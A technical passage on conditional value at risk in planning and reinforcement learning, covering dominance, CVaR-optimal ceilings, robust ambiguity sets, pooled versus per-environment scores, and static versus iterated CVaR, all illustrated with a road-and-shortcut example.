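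Dominance is equivalent to having a CVaR at least as high at every level. One direction follows from the maximisation formula for CVaR: if X has the smaller shortfall at every threshold w, the expression in braces is at least as large for X at every w, and so is its maximum. For the other direction, the expected shortfall can be recovered from the CVaRs:

$$\mathbb{E}[(t-G)^+] = \max_{0 < \alpha \le 1}\ \alpha\,\big(t - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\big)$$

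for any t at or above the lowest possible return, and below that the shortfall is zero. Higher CVaRs at every level therefore mean smaller shortfalls at every target. Mansini and colleagues state the equivalence in terms of Lorenz curves, where the dominating policy's curve never drops below the other's. *Higher order measures of risk and stochastic dominance* (2024) proves a more general version, which pairs a whole family of dominance relations with matching risk measures.

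One policy can dominate another even if its best outcome is worse. For example, a road that returns 9 or 5 with equal probability dominates one that returns 12 or 0 with equal probability. The first road has a mean return of 7, compared with 6 for the second, and for α up to 0.5 its CVaR is 5, compared with 0.

The shortcut doesn't dominate the main road. Its expected shortfall is lower for a target of 10 (3 against 4) but higher for a target of 6 (2.8 against 0). Comparing worst possible returns shows this more quickly, because the policy with the lower worst return has a lower CVaR once α is small enough. A policy with the highest mean and a small chance of a crash therefore has a lower CVaR, at some level α, than any policy that never does as badly.

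With the same number of rollouts from two policies, a few lines of code can check for dominance by sorting each set of returns from worst to best and computing its running total. If the first policy's running total is never below the second's, the first policy dominates in the sample, and its sample CVaR is at least as high at every level. A test at one fixed level doesn't require dominance, because it depends only on which policy has the higher CVaR at that level.

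### Computing the ceiling

The CVaR-optimal planner is harder to build than the other two. A policy that depends only on the current state can always achieve the highest mean, but achieving the highest CVaR may require a policy that also depends on earlier events, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

A small change to the road example shows why. Suppose that one trip in twenty meets a delay costing 100 points before it reaches the junction. At α = 0.1 there are four ways to choose a road:

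| After no delay | After a delay | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | Main road | −44 |
| Main road | Shortcut | −43.5 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | −70 |
| Shortcut | Main road | −70.5 |

The best policy takes the shortcut only after a delay. A delayed trip falls in the tail on either road, so only its average return matters, which is higher on the shortcut. Without a delay, the main road is better because a crash on the shortcut would add a new bad outcome to the tail. The junction is the same in both cases, so a planner that chooses based only on the junction can't reach −43.5.

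The remedy is to add the reward collected so far to the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits this idea to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. The planner fixes a threshold w and tracks how many points it still needs to reach w. It finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall at the end, divides that shortfall by α, and subtracts the result from w. It repeats the calculation for other thresholds, and the highest value it finds is the ceiling.

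In the delayed-trip example the best threshold is 6. After a delay, the planner needs 106 more points to reach it and falls short by an average of 99 on the shortcut and 100 on the main road, so it takes the shortcut. Without a delay, it needs 6 points and falls short by an average of 2.8 on the shortcut and 0 on the main road, so it takes the main road. Delays have probability 0.05, so the average shortfall over all trips is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, and the CVaR at level 0.1 is 6 − 4.95/0.1 = −43.5.

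*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a version of this method that works backwards with whole return distributions. In a known model with a finite horizon, it reaches the optimum after as many iterations as the horizon has steps. However, the extended problem can be very large, because the running total can take a continuum of values even when the original problem has only a few states. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* adds that the extended problem has sparse rewards, which make it hard to work out which actions led to them, so researchers often use workarounds such as capping the reward.

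Chow and colleagues proposed a popular alternative in 2015 that tracks a tail level between 0 and 1 instead of accumulated reward. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can return a suboptimal policy however finely the planner divides up the levels. CVaR is the lowest mean over reweighted outcomes, so a policy has to do well against the worst reweighting. The method in effect lets the planner pick its actions after the reweighting is known, which no real policy can do. The value it computes may therefore be higher than any policy can achieve, so it isn't safe to use as a ceiling. Methods that track accumulated reward don't have this fault.

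Godbout and Durand also found an MDP in which no single level-tracking policy is optimal for every starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. A test at several levels should likewise compute a separate ceiling for each level.

Several policies can tie for the highest CVaR, and their means may differ a lot. In an inventory problem, Rigter and colleagues compared two risk-averse planners that both averaged a profit of 13 to 14 in the worst 2 per cent of runs. Over all runs, one averaged a profit of 114 and the other 150, because the second went back to maximising profit whenever a run could no longer end in the tail. The expected-return planner averaged a profit of 164 over all runs but a loss of 16 in the worst 2 per cent. Protecting the tail therefore lowered mean profit by about 14, though a comparison with the planner that averaged 114 would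 have put the reduction at about 50. Both risk-averse planners used the method of Chow and colleagues, so the highest achievable CVaR may be somewhat higher than either of them reached.

### Diagnosing a low score

A planner that maximises expected return with the true model can have a lower CVaR than a robust planner even when everything works correctly, but a bug can also cause the lower score. The first check is to compare their mean returns. If the robust planner's mean is also higher, by more than sampling error could explain, the other planner isn't maximising expected return in the test environment. Its model may differ from the simulator, it may discount rewards differently from the test, or its search may be too weak.

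Pariente and Indelman's results include both patterns. They compared standard tree-search planners with versions that apply CVaR to the cost of each step. These versions are risk-averse rather than robust, but the check is the same. One task, a pursuit game called LaserTag, has danger zones where a step returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so a planner that maximises the mean gains nothing by avoiding them. The standard planner POMCPOW had a mean return of −1.0 and a CVaR of −83.2 at α = 0.1, while its risk-averse version had −4.3 and −11.5. A difference in objectives would produce this pattern, but POMCPOW's mean has a margin of error of 3.5, so the results show at most that its mean was no worse.

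In Pariente and Indelman's LightDark task, where a robot has to navigate around obstacles, POMCPOW had a mean of −104.1 and its risk-averse version −23.3. They take this to indicate that avoiding dangerous states also improves expected performance. That may well be true of the task, but then a planner that really maximised expected performance would have avoided those states too, so part of POMCPOW's low CVaR there must come from the search or its settings. Tuning may be one cause, since the experimenters tuned every planner, including the standard ones, for the CVaR-based score. Even in LaserTag, PFT-DPW, the other standard planner they tested, had a lower mean than its risk-averse version, −13.3 against −6.3.

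Once the means are in the right order, the next step is to add a CVaR-optimal planner that has the true model, whose CVaR should be the highest achievable. If it scores well above the expected-return planner, the difference in objectives explains the gap. If the robust planner scores above this ceiling, either the ceiling is wrong or the sample is too small. Approximate planners often fall short of the optimum. In a betting game, two tree-search methods that Trinh and colleagues designed for the same CVaR target scored −5.6 and −13.7, so at least the second was some way from the best policy. The ceiling planner also has to maximise the same kind of CVaR that the test reports, because a planner that applies CVaR afresh at every step solves a different problem.

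The next check is to repeat the whole comparison at α = 1, where the CVaR code should return the ordinary mean and the expected-return planner should come first or tie. The CVaR-optimal planner should match it when rerun at α = 1. Pariente and Indelman ran this check on PFT-DPW. At α = 1, the risk-averse version had a mean return of −109.9 in LightDark and the standard version −107.3, with overlapping margins of error. In LaserTag, the figures were −13.6 and −14.6. Such agreement shows that the two programs treat rewards and discounting alike. It doesn't show that either has found the best policy, since both may rely on the same weak search.

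One test for a weak search is to give the expected-return planner more time and a longer horizon until its mean return stops rising. A planner that looks only five steps ahead can't account for a crash on the sixth, even with the exact crash probability in its model. Raising one setting while the time limit stays fixed may make the planner do worse. When Pariente and Indelman raised the number of particles (the samples that represent the planner's belief) to 500 with 4 seconds per move, both planners did worse in LaserTag, probably because they had less time left to look ahead.

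In this example, sampling noise can make the check on the means give the wrong result much more easily than it can reverse the CVaR ranking. In nearly one in four tests of 100 trips on the shortcut, seven or more crashes bring the average below the main road's 6. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the true-model planner had failed to find the highest mean. The one-point difference in means reaches two standard errors only after about 700 trips. The CVaR ranking at α = 0.1 is more stable because a single crash in 100 trips lowers the shortcut's sample CVaR to 4, below the main road's, and fewer than one test in a hundred has no crash.

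## When planning for the worst model improves the tail

CVaR at level α is the worst-case mean return when the probabilities of the outcomes can change but none can grow by more than a factor of 1/α. A robust planner also computes a worst-case mean, over the models in its ambiguity set. How well it protects the tail depends on how closely those models match the changes that CVaR allows.

### Reweighting the outcomes

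Let the possible returns be $x_1 \le \dots \le x_m$, with true probabilities $p_i$, and let $q_i$ be the altered probabilities. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i x_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \ \sum_i q_i = 1\Big\}$$

This is the dual form of CVaR. The minimising q assigns the worst outcome as much probability as its cap allows, which is $p_1/\alpha$, then does the same for the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. No other q gives a lower mean, because lowering the mean requires moving probability from higher returns to lower ones, and the lower returns are already at their caps. The total reaches 1 when the original probabilities of the chosen outcomes add up to α. The result is the worst α share of outcomes, with their probabilities scaled up by 1/α, so its mean is the tail average. The last outcome gets only the remaining probability,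 which is the same split that the direct calculation makes at the edge of the tail.

On the shortcut at α = 0.1, the cap lets the crash probability rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Ordinary trips have the remaining probability of 0.5, so the mean is 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10 = −20. The CVaR of −20 therefore equals the mean return on a road where crashes are ten times as common.

Godbout and Durand call 1/α a perturbation budget. At α = 1 the budget is 1, which permits no change to the probabilities, so CVaR equals the mean. A smaller α gives a larger budget, which can lower the minimum mean. Because the changes multiply probabilities, an outcome with probability zero stays at zero whatever the budget. The main road returns 6 on every trip, so no reweighting can lower its mean.

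The same construction covers other risk measures. Grand-Clément gives the general theorem that, for a finite number of outcomes, every coherent risk measure is the lowest mean over some fixed set of distributions. For the ordinary mean, the set contains only the true distribution, and for the worst possible outcome, it contains every distribution over the outcomes that can occur. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes CVaR as a worst case over a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions.

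The shape of the set matters as well as its size. The set could instead contain every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one is at most −ln α (the divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case mean is then the entropic value at risk rather than CVaR. For the shortcut at α = 0.1, this set allows a crash probability of about 0.885 and gives a value of about −43, compared with −20 for CVaR. A robust planner with this set would be much more cautious than a CVaR planner at the same nominal level.

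### The tail level implied by an ambiguity set

The robust planner in the road example allows for a crash probability of up to 0.10, which is twice the true 0.05. Doubling is what the dual form permits at α = 0.5, and both calculations value the shortcut at 4. In general, if the true crash probability is p and the planner allows for anything up to $\bar p$, its worst-case mean for the shortcut is the CVaR at

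$$\alpha = \frac{p}{\bar p}$$

With p = 0.05, this gives the following values:

| Highest crash probability allowed | Implied tail level | Worst-case mean on the shortcut | Road chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 7 | Shortcut |
| 0.06 | 0.83 | 6.4 | Shortcut |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 4 | Main road |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −2 | Main road |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | −20 | Main road |

To match a test at α = 0.1, the planner would have to allow for a crash on half of its trips, which is far more than anyone would infer from a record of five crashes in a hundred. The robust planner does well in the test only because every level below 0.75 favours the main road, and both its implied level of 0.5 and the test's level of 0.1 are below 0.75.

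The implied level depends on the true crash probability, which the planner doesn't have. If that probability is 0.001 and the planner allows for up to 0.10, the implied level is 0.01. The planner is then ten times stricter than a test at α = 0.1, so it stays on the main road and scores 6 when the shortcut would have scored 9.4.

More data also changes the implied level. Simeone gives a formula for a set that contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, given the number of observations. If that probability is 95 per cent and one recorded trip in twenty ends in a crash, the highest crash probability in the set is about 0.20 after 100 trips, 0.097 after 1,000 and 0.065 after 10,000. The implied tail levels are 0.25, 0.52 and 0.77, and the planner switches to the shortcut at the last. The α of a test expresses how much bad runs matter, so there is no reason to change it as more trips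 are recorded.

### A budget for the whole trajectory

For problems with many steps, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that the CVaR of a policy's total cost equals its expected cost under the worst errors in the model. This holds when the errors stay within a budget for the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

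In their setting, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at step t by factors $\delta_t$. The altered numbers must still be probabilities that add up to 1. Along every possible trajectory, the product of the factors may not exceed a budget η. Written for returns, the theorem is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(G) = \min_{\delta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[G] \;:\; \delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \eta \ \text{ on every trajectory}\Big\}$$

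where $\hat P$ is the altered model. At α = 0.1 the budget is 10. An adversary that makes one bad move five times as likely can then only double the probability of the next one, unless it has made some other move on the same trajectory less likely.

The proof uses the dual form. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the factors is the ratio of its altered probability to its original one. Capping this product at η therefore imposes the dual form's cap on each outcome, where the outcomes are trajectories. Conversely, any reweighting of whole trajectories splits into step-by-step factors by the chain rule of probability.

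Those factors may have to depend on the full history so far. Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of only the current state, the action and the next state, while Grand-Clément's version allows the full history. The difference matters in the example where the trip has a 0.05 probability of a 100-point delay before the junction. At α = 0.1, a policy that always takes the shortcut has a CVaR of −70. The worst reweighting raises the probability of a delay to 0.5. It leaves the crash probability at 0.05 after a delay, because those trips are already in the tail, but raises it to 0.95 on trips without a delay. If the adversary had to use the same crash probability in both cases, the lowest mean it could reach within the budget would be −43. The theorem therefore holds only if the factors can depend on the history or the state records the relevant part of it.

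The "model errors" in the theorem differ from an ordinary mistake in a table of probabilities because they can change during an episode. A planner with a wrong crash probability uses the same wrong number on every trip, but the adversary can choose a new one mid-trip in response to earlier events. A policy protected against this adversary is also protected against fixed errors of the same size. Its CVaR in a test is therefore also a lower bound on its mean return in any environment where no trajectory is more than 1/α times as likely as in the test. The bound doesn't cover hazards that were absent from the test, because their probability there was zero and multiplying it by 1/α still gives zero.

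It is less clear how to choose the budget on statistical grounds. A reviewer of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* called the budget unintuitive and asked whether it had a realistic interpretation. Chow and colleagues replied that it resembles an earlier model in which errors occur independently at each step, so that their total along a trajectory is bounded with high probability. They conceded that rigorously linking their budget to a statistical model of error would need further work. Without that link, α = 0.1 specifies which bad runs count, and it would be a stretch to present it as an estimate of how wrong the model is.

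Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) nevertheless base a practical training method on the theorem in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They use a diffusion model, which generates a whole trajectory at once by removing noise in stages. They steer it towards trajectories with low returns and train the policy on the results. The exact reweighting would multiply the probability of every trajectory in the worst α share by 1/α and discard the rest. Because they don't know in advance where that share ends, they favour low returns smoothly, with weights proportional to $e^{-cG}$, and describe how to tune the steering so that it respects the cap. On the shortcut at α = 0.1, the largest c that respects the cap is about 0.049, which raises the crash probability to 0.5.

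None of this depends on the planning algorithm in Chow and colleagues' paper, which can return a suboptimal policy. The theorem concerns the value of a given policy and holds whatever method produced that policy.

### Errors at every step

Most robust planners use rectangular ambiguity sets, so the adversary can choose the worst model in the set at every step, with no budget for the whole trajectory.

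Suppose an episode consists of five independent trips on the shortcut, each with a crash probability of 0.05, and the episode's return is the sum of the trips' returns. The mean return is 35. If the adversary can multiply the crash probability by 10 on every trip, the mean falls to −20 per trip and −100 per episode. If it can instead multiply the probability of any full sequence of five trips by at most 10, the lowest mean is about −24, which is the CVaR of the total return at α = 0.1. The worst tenth of episodes contain 1.24 crashes on average, compared with 2.5 when the limit applies to each trip separately.

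The gap arises because the factors compound. Five crashes in one episode have a true probability of about 3 in 10 million. Multiplying the crash probability by 10 on each trip raises this to 1 in 32, an increase by a factor of 100,000, whereas the trajectory budget allows a factor of 10.

Chow and colleagues call the per-step version very conservative for this reason. They credit Osogami with showing in 2012 that such sets correspond to a risk measure applied again at each step. Grand-Clément gives the set for CVaR as every next-state distribution in which no probability exceeds 1/α times its true value. A robust planner with that set maximises iterated CVaR, which differs from the static CVaR of the whole return.

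A separate cap for each step usually gives the more pessimistic figure, but not always. Suppose a trip has two hazards in a row, each with a 0.05 probability of ending it with a return of −50, and a trip that survives both returns 10. At α = 0.1 the static CVaR is −48.5. With a cap of 10 at each hazard, the worst-case mean is −20 from the second hazard onward and 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × (−20) = −35 for the whole trip. The trajectory adversary does more damage because it can carry unused budget from the first hazard to the second. Raising the probability of the first crash to 0.5 lowers the probability of passing the first hazard safely from 0.95 to 0.5. On trips that pass, the adversary can then multiply the second crash probability by 19, while the per-step cap limits that multiplier to 10.

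A smaller cap can make the two figures match in a particular problem. In the five-trip example, a cap of about 5 on each trip reproduces the static CVaR, but a single trip needs a cap of 10. *ACReL* (2021), a paper on adversarial training for CVaR, similarly argues that a sensible limit is hard to set for each time step, and uses a budget over the whole trajectory instead.

Grand-Clément describes a compromise called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the adversary may depart from the expected model only a fixed number of times per episode. If the adversary can multiply the crash probability by 10 on just one of the five trips, the worst-case mean is 4 × 7 − 20 = 8. With two such trips it is −19, and with three it is −46. This model is easier to solve than a general non-rectangular one because the planner only has to count the departures. However, it assumes the planner can tell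 when one has occurred. A driver who crashes once learns very little about whether the crash probability on that trip was 0.05 or 0.5.

### Two cases where robustness does not help

A robust planner can do everything correctly, with a set that contains the true model, and still get a poor CVaR.

Suppose about 1,800 recorded trips have narrowed the crash probability on the shortcut to between 0.04 and 0.06. With an upper limit of 0.06, the robust planner takes the shortcut, as in the table above. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −20, the same as the expected-return planner's, even though its true mean return of 7 is above its computed worst case of 6.4.

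In the other case, robustness makes the score worse. The main road now returns 7.5 on every trip, but it is new, and the robust planner allows for an average as low as 5. It knows the shortcut's returns exactly, and their mean is 7, so it takes the shortcut and has a CVaR of −20. The expected-return planner with the true model compares 7.5 with 7, takes the main road and has a CVaR of 7.5. The robust planner loses 27.5 points of CVaR and half a point of mean return because it is uncertain only about the safe road. CVaR does not reflect this uncertainty, because the main road's actual return is always 7.5 and reweighting its outcomes leaves that value unchanged.

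An ambiguity set improves the tail only where it raises the probability of the outcomes in the tail. In the first case, the set raises the crash probability by too little. In the second, it leaves the crash probability unchanged and lowers the value of a road that never has a bad trip.

Uncertainty sets built from data often raise the probabilities that matter for the tail, because confidence intervals for rare events are wide relative to the events' frequency. If an outcome occurs on 50 of 100 trips, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval is about 1.2 times the observed frequency. For 5 occurrences it is a little over twice the frequency, and for a single occurrence more than five times. Rare disasters therefore get the largest multipliers, as long as the records are short. Even after a hundred trips without a crash, the upper limit on the crash probability is about 0.036. If a crash would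 return −500, the shortcut's worst-case mean is about −8, and the robust planner stays on the main road. A CVaR planner that used the observed frequencies as its model would give crashes a probability of zero, and no choice of α would make it avoid them.

This protection is weakest against a familiar hazard, because a long record narrows its interval even if it is the main cause of bad runs. An unfamiliar but safe alternative has a wide interval.

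When the robust policy $\pi_R$ and the expected-return policy $\pi_E$ differ, a pair of conditions is enough to ensure that the robust one has at least as high a CVaR. Let W(π) be the lowest mean return of policy π over the models in the ambiguity set. If W is no higher than CVaR for the robust policy, and no lower than CVaR for the expected-return policy, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_R}) \ge W(\pi_R) \ge W(\pi_E) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_E})$$

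The middle inequality holds because the robust planner picks the policy with the highest W. In the original example, the chain is 6 ≥ 6 ≥ 4 ≥ −20. With the new main road, the first condition fails because the robust planner computes a W of 7 for the shortcut, but the shortcut's CVaR is −20. When the true crash probability is 0.001, the second condition fails because the shortcut's W is only 4, but its CVaR is 9.4.

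An experimenter can check both conditions in a test by using the planner's code to compute W for each policy and the rollouts to estimate its CVaR. If W for the robust policy is well above its CVaR, the set doesn't cover that policy's tail, and a good ranking in that test is no reason to expect a good ranking in the next one.

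## Deciding what the tail is taken over

Two experimenters can correctly compute CVaR at α = 0.1 for the same planner and get different values. They may have collected returns from different sets of episodes or applied CVaR at different points within an episode, and either difference can reverse a ranking of planners.

### One environment or several

Suppose a test has two equally likely environments and uses α = 0.5. Planner A always gets 10 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Planner B gets 8 or 1 with equal probability in each environment.

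One way to score them is to pool all the episodes and average the worst half. A's worst half is its episodes in the second environment, so it scores 0. B's worst half is the episodes that returned 1, so it scores 1 and ranks first. Another way is to compute CVaR in each environment separately and average the results. A's returns don't vary within an environment, so its CVaRs are 10 and 0, which average 5. B's are both 1, so A ranks first.

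A third score, which *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls Bayesian epistemic CVaR, takes the tail over environments instead of episodes. It computes the planner's mean return in each possible environment and averages the lowest of these means.

| What the score averages, at α = 0.5 | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes (the ordinary mean) | 5 | 4.5 |
| The worst half of all episodes, pooled | 0 | 1 |
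| The separate CVaRs of the environments | 5 | 1 |
| The worst half of the environments' mean returns | 0 | 4.5 |

Pooled CVaR is never higher than either of the other two tail scores. CVaR is a maximum over thresholds. Pooling uses the same threshold for every environment, while calculating CVaR separately allows the best threshold for each. Replacing each return with its environment's mean removes the variation due to chance within that environment, which can only raise CVaR or leave it unchanged.

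The right score depends on who bears the bad outcomes. Pooled CVaR suits someone who will run one episode in an environment they can't identify beforehand. The third score suits someone who will run thousands of episodes in a single unknown environment, where chance averages out. When α is small enough, that score is the lowest mean return of any possible environment, which a robust planner maximises if its ambiguity set contains the same environments. The average of the separate CVaRs describes the tail that a typical client faces if each client has a different environment, but it can hide a client who gets 0 every time.

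Pooled CVaR also depends on the mix of environments. If the second environment made up a tenth of the test instead of half, A's pooled CVaR would be 8 and B's would still be 1. A has the higher pooled CVaR whenever that environment's share is below 45 per cent. An experimenter who pools episodes therefore needs to justify the mix, and the number of maps of each kind in a benchmark is a weak justification.

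With several environments, the meaning of "the true model" also becomes unclear. Suppose the shortcut's crash probability is 0.02 on half of all days and 0.08 on the rest. An expected-return planner that knows only these odds faces an average crash probability of 0.05. It takes the shortcut every day, and its pooled CVaR is −20 at α = 0.1. A planner that knows each day's probability takes the shortcut on the safer days, when its mean return is 8.8, and the main road on the others, when the shortcut's mean is 5.2. Only one trip in a hundred then ends in a crash, and the pooled CVaR is 0.4. Either planner could be said to have the true model. A robust planner that always takes the main road has a CVaR of 6, which is 26 higher than the first planner's but only 5.6 higher than the second's.

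### Counting ignorance and chance together

A planner can also optimise the pooled score directly. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) contrasts the CVaR of the return in one known MDP with its CVaR in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the planner starts with a prior over the possible tables of transition probabilities and updates it by Bayes' rule during the episode. The state includes the history so far, so the policy can respond to what the planner has learned.

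Their example is an automated taxi. At the start of the day, the taxi doesn't know which roads are busy, but it can find out by driving on them. Traffic lights and pedestrians also cause random delays, which remain however much experience the taxi gains. A very late arrival may come from a busy road, a run of red lights or both. The passenger is equally late whatever the cause, and the CVaR of the Bayes-adaptive return doesn't distinguish between the causes.

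Rigter and colleagues show how the two sources combine. They prove that in the Bayes-adaptive case, the worst-case reweighting behind CVaR can change both the prior and the transition probabilities, but the product of the two changes along any history can't exceed 1/α, which is 2 at α = 0.5. For planner A, the worst reweighting applies the full factor of 2 to the prior, which makes the second environment certain. For planner B, changing the environment has no effect, so the reweighting instead doubles the probability of a return of 1.

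Replacing the prior with its average model leaves out part of this risk. One of their test problems is a six-round betting game in which the player starts with 10 and doesn't know the probability of winning. The prior is a beta distribution with parameters 10/11 and 1/11, so the average probability of losing a round is 1/11. If every round had exactly that probability, the chance of losing all six would be about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the prior it is about 1 in 54, because the prior gives substantial weight to games that the player nearly always loses. At α = 0.03, losing all six rounds can account for more than half of the tail. A planner that used the average model had a CVaR of 0 at this level, while a player who never bets keeps the original 10.

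Rigter and colleagues matched the test to the objective by drawing a new environment from the prior for each of 2,000 episodes and pooling the returns. But the method needs a prior, and the robust planner's ambiguity set doesn't provide one.

### Training runs

Planners that learn from experience have another source of spread in their returns, because training the same program with different random seeds usually produces different policies. Suppose nine trained policies return 8 in every episode and a tenth always returns 0. At α = 0.1, pooling their episodes gives a CVaR of 0, while averaging the ten separate CVaRs gives 7.2.

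The first figure describes the risk of training once and deploying the resulting policy. It overstates the risk for a team that can test all ten policies and discard the bad one. Nobody can discard a bad episode after deployment. Results from several seeds should therefore be reported separately for each run, so that readers can see whether the tail comes from one failed run or from rare bad episodes in all of them.

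### Whole episodes, successive steps and believed states

The other choice is where in the episode to apply CVaR. Static CVaR is applied at the start, to the return of the whole episode. All the CVaR figures for the road example are static.

Iterated CVaR applies the measure afresh at each step to the reward and the value of what follows:

$$V(s) = \max_a\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

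The randomness inside the brackets comes from the next state s'. Replacing CVaR with the mean gives the ordinary backward recursion of an expected-return planner.

To see how far apart the two can be, take two independent steps that each pay 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The total is 2 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18, and 0 with probability 0.01. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is

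$$\frac{0.01 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 1}{0.1} = 0.9$$

Iterated CVaR works backwards from the second step. That step gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.1, which makes up the whole tail, so its value is 0. The first step has the same reward distribution, and adding the second step's value of 0 doesn't change it, so the value of the whole episode is also 0. This is the return when both steps fail, which happens once in a hundred episodes.

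The gap between static and iterated CVaR grows with episode length. Over ten such steps, the mean is 9 and static CVaR is about 7.2, but iterated CVaR is still 0, a return that has a one in ten billion chance of occurring. Iterated CVaR isn't always lower, as the trip with two successive hazards showed. But the same α can mean very different degrees of caution under the two measures, and iterated CVaR is often far stricter over a long episode.

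Researchers use the iterated version largely because it is easier to compute. Pariente and Indelman (2026) chose it in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* because the recursive equations for static CVaR are hard to solve. However, the error bounds for iterated CVaR grow by a factor of 1/α with every step of the horizon, as they note in their later paper on the CVaR of the immediate cost. At α = 0.1, ten steps multiply the bound by ten billion, which makes it too loose to be useful in practice.

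The later paper proposes a third version for problems where the planner can't see the state. At each step, the planner has a belief $b_t$ about its state x. The method takes the CVaR of the immediate reward over that belief and then adds up the steps in the ordinary way:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\;x \sim b_t}\big[r(x, a_t)\big]\Big]$$

If a robot believes that it is in a danger zone with probability 0.1, this score at α = 0.1 is the same as if the robot were certain to be there. The method still averages over future beliefs, so any planner built for expected return can use it with a modified reward calculation.

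The result in the two-step example depends on what the planner can observe. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 and a bad state gives 0, and the state at each step is good with probability 0.9.

| How the states arise | Mean | Static | Iterated | Per-step, over beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, seen before acting | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Independent, hidden | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
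| One draw for both steps, seen before acting | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

When the planner sees the state, its belief contains no uncertainty and the per-step score is the mean. In the last row, one episode in ten has a return of zero, which the per-step score doesn't reflect at all. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that their method doesn't directly control the tail of the whole return and may understate the risk when costs at different steps are strongly correlated.

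The iterated score in the middle row is 1.8 because their definition averages the immediate cost over the belief and applies CVaR only to changes in the belief, and here the belief stays the same. Their formula for static CVaR uses the same belief-averaged costs and would also give 1.8, but the table uses the rewards that the planner actually collects. For a published score under partial observability, it is worth checking whether the experimenters recorded belief-averaged costs or collected rewards.

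The choice between the versions depends on how harm accumulates. If only the total matters, as with money or travel time, static CVaR is the right measure. If a single bad step does damage that later rewards can't repair, the per-step version comes closer to measuring the harm, although a count of such steps would be easier to interpret. The best argument for iterated CVaR is that it avoids a peculiarity of static CVaR, under which the plan chosen at the start of an episode can stop being optimal partway through.

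### Why the best plan can change halfway

A criterion is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start is still best when the planner applies the same criterion later. Expected return has this property, but static CVaR at a fixed level doesn't.

The trip with a one-in-twenty chance of a delay before the junction shows the conflict. At α = 0.1, its best plan takes the shortcut only after a delay. But if a delayed planner recomputes CVaR at α = 0.1 for the rest of the trip when it reaches the junction, the shortcut scores −20 and the main road scores 6, so it abandons its plan and takes the main road. Doing this on every delayed trip lowers the CVaR of the whole trip from −43.5 to −44.

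The level at the junction depends on whether there has been a delay. Godbout and Durand write the level after several steps as α, the starting level of 0.1, times the product of the reweighting factors so far. The worst reweighting raises the probability of a delay from 0.05 to 0.5, a factor of 10, so the level after a delay is 0.1 × 10 = 1. At that level CVaR is the mean, which is higher on the shortcut. The same reweighting lowers the probability of no delay from 0.95 to 0.5, so the level without a delay is about 0.053, and at that level CVaR is higher on the main road.

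Tree-search planners usually replan after every move. Any planner that does so can end up following a policy it would have rejected at the start if it maximises static CVaR from the current state and resets the level to α each time.

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, give an example in which static CVaR fails to penalise waste. Restated in terms of returns, the example has two steps, a discount factor of 0.4 and α = 0.5. A player can wait for free or pay 0.5 to leave. Waiting leads, half the time, to a state that costs 1 at the next step. Waiting twice returns 0 or −0.4 with equal probability. Waiting once and then paying, if still able to, returns −0.2 or −0.4. Paying at the last step gains nothing, but both policies have a CVaR of −0.4 because the payment falls outside the tail.

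A more basic objection is that static CVaR can make an action depend on events that can no longer happen. Under a definition by Shapiro that Bäuerle and Ott cite, a time-consistent action shouldn't depend on such events. In the road example, a delayed driver should take the shortcut if one trip in twenty is delayed. If one trip in five were delayed, the tail would hold only half of the delayed trips, the level after a delay would be 0.5, and the main road would be better. It seems odd that the choice should depend on how likely the delay was, since the driver has already been delayed. The choice depends on this because static CVaR scores the policy over all trips, including those without a delay.

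*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. Under that definition, anyone who wants CVaR to be time-consistent has to accept the iterated version and its compounding caution. Time consistency matters more for the planner, which has further decisions to make, than for scoring a finished test, where no decisions remain.

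### Tracking the reward so far

A planner can carry out the best static plan without changing its mind if it tracks how much it still needs to reach a threshold, as in the calculation of the highest achievable CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott, who published this method in 2011, also allow for discounting. After a reward of $r_t$, the threshold $w_t$ becomes

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{w_t - r_t}{\gamma}$$

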